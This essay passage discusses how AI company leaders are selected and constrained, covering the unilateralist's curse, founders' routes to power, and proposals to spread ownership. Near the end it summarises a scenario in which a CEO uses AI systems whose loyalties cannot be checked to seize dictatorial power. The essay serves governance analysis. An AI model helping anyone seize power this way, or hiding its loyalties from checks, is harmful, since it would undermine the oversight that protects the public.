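Society would usually escape the mistake if only one person were deciding, but probably not if ten people were each deciding separately, even if none of them were greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should be less willing to act alone, for example by deferring to what most of the group would choose.

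The curse doesn't fit AI companies perfectly. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy* notes that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have warned that AI could cause human extinction, whereas most heads of the largest technology companies dismiss or play down the risk. So the founders of specialist AI companies were apparently not the people who thought AI was safest. They may have been unusually optimistic about their own ability to make it safe, or they may have believed that others would build it anyway, as Altman did when he proposed to Musk that someone other than Google should do it first. The curse is strongest when everyone else's restraint would have prevented the harm, which was less true once several companies were competing.

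If leaders take risks because they are too optimistic, we should see them take fewer after an independent group shows them that their estimates are too favourable. A leader who values each additional unit of resources as much as the last might accept the correction and go ahead anyway.

### Leaders who came by another route

Some people with authority over frontier AI never went through founder selection. Sundar Pichai had worked at Google for eleven years when he became its chief executive in 2015, and Satya Nadella had worked at Microsoft for more than twenty when he took over in 2014. Large companies also promote ambitious people, but a manager who risked a whole division at even odds and lost would probably not be promoted again. Founders sometimes keep control of a company after a promoted manager takes over, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did at Google by keeping a majority of the shareholder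 votes.

Scientific reputation is another route to leading an AI lab. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google and then ran it as an employee, so he didn't have to refuse every buyer to lead a major lab. In 2024 investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a company with no product that Ilya Sutskever had co-founded a few months earlier, presumably because of his record as a researcher. Scientists can be as competitive as entrepreneurs, but such funding rewards past discoveries more clearly than it rewards a desire for limitless wealth.

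The founders who did come through business had often been selected in other industries first. Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang were already rich or controlled profitable companies when they began to invest heavily in advanced AI, so they could pay for much of the early work without persuading sceptical investors. Most of their selection had happened in online payments, social networks and finance, so counting the AI industry as another strong filter would be a mistake.

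### Can anyone stop them?

Even a leader with limitless aims needs other people's cooperation. Employees can leave, directors can dismiss a chief executive, investors can withhold money and courts can stop a company from breaking the law. Competition also limits leaders' choices. If every AI company has to release better models quickly or lose its customers, a modest leader and an insatiable one may make many of the same decisions. Carnegie thought this was true of steelmakers.

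These pressures also affect what leaders say. According to *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy*, AI founders' private conversations and older statements suggest that their fears of extinction are genuine. But as their companies have grown and come under pressure from investors and regulators, even worried leaders such as Altman have begun to play down the danger in public. If outside pressure can change what a chief executive says about extinction, it can probably also change other decisions, sometimes for the worse.

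The constraints also vary between companies. In 2023, OpenAI employees used their power to bring back the leader the directors had dismissed. At Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold most of the votes. More capable AI could weaken employees' influence everywhere, because a leader who can replace most of the staff with AI no longer has to fear a walkout. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which might survive without wide support if machines did their policing and surveillance.

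AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator. The group's members put the chance that a chief executive will do this at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. These are guesses, and the scenario assumes that one company has a large lead, that nobody can reliably check what its AI systems are loyal to, and that its chief executive is power-hungry. Readers are left to decide how doubtful the last assumption is. The selection argument is meant to support that assumption, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify raising or lowering the group's figures by much. The group also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover, starting by making AI companies more open about what they are doing.

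Public criticism of AI leaders is often more about their honesty than the size of their ambitions. The full title of the New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) includes the question of whether he can be trusted. That is a separate worry, since leaders can be honest or deceptive whether their aims are modest or limitless.

Altman has suggested that the power at stake in AI changes the people who compete for it. After someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house in April 2026, he wrote that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic and "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports. If he is right, the change comes from being close to power rather than from how founders are selected, so more modest leaders might come to feel the same temptation.

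The natural response is to spread power. In TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* (2026), Altman contrasts a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He heads one of those companies, so his actions will be better evidence than this statement. Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (2025) proposes that AI companies let investors around the world buy shares in them. A reader's comment objects that the plan seems to legitimize extra influence for founders and early investors. Another comment suggests that it could work if companies greatly diluted or redistributed existing holdings, so that a few early owners didn't keep most of the votes. Selling ordinary shares to millions of people would spread the wealth from AI, but at companies such as Meta and SpaceX it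 would leave the founders in charge.
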